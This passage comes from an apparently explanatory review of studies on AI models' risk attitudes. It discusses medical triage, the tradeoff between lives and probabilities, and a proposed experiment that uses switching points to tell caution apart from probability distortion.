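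The model might choose a cautious action because it is averse to risk, or because it considers a crash or an untreated illness so bad that even a risk-neutral calculation would recommend that action. The study controls for perceived danger but not for the utility of the outcomes, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

In medicine, a model that looks cautious when it considers patients one at a time might increase the total risk. Giving one patient a more urgent rating reduces that patient's risk, but in a crowded emergency room it makes others wait longer.

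### Lives and probabilities together

These studies provide more evidence about gambles for money, points and chips than about choices that affect several people. Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates compare numbers of lives but leave out probability, and Wasson and colleagues compare wrongs that are certain to occur. Sun and colleagues used a simulated drone and simulated patients. None of the seven studies measured acts with real effects, although Marks and Vollberg mention that the trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them.

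Thoma's bus offers a simple way to combine lives and probabilities. A researcher could ask a model to choose between saving some people for certain and a chance of saving three, then raise that chance until the model switches to the gamble. The switching point depends on how the model handles risk:

| Saved for certain | Risk-neutral | Squared weights | Distortion with $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
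| One | 33% | 58% | 47% |
| Two | 67% | 82% | 53% |

A researcher can use the question about two people to tell caution from distorted probabilities, because caution delays the switch and distortion brings it forward. In the question about one person, both delay the switch. The researcher would have to ask each question in both orders and compare the answers before averaging them.
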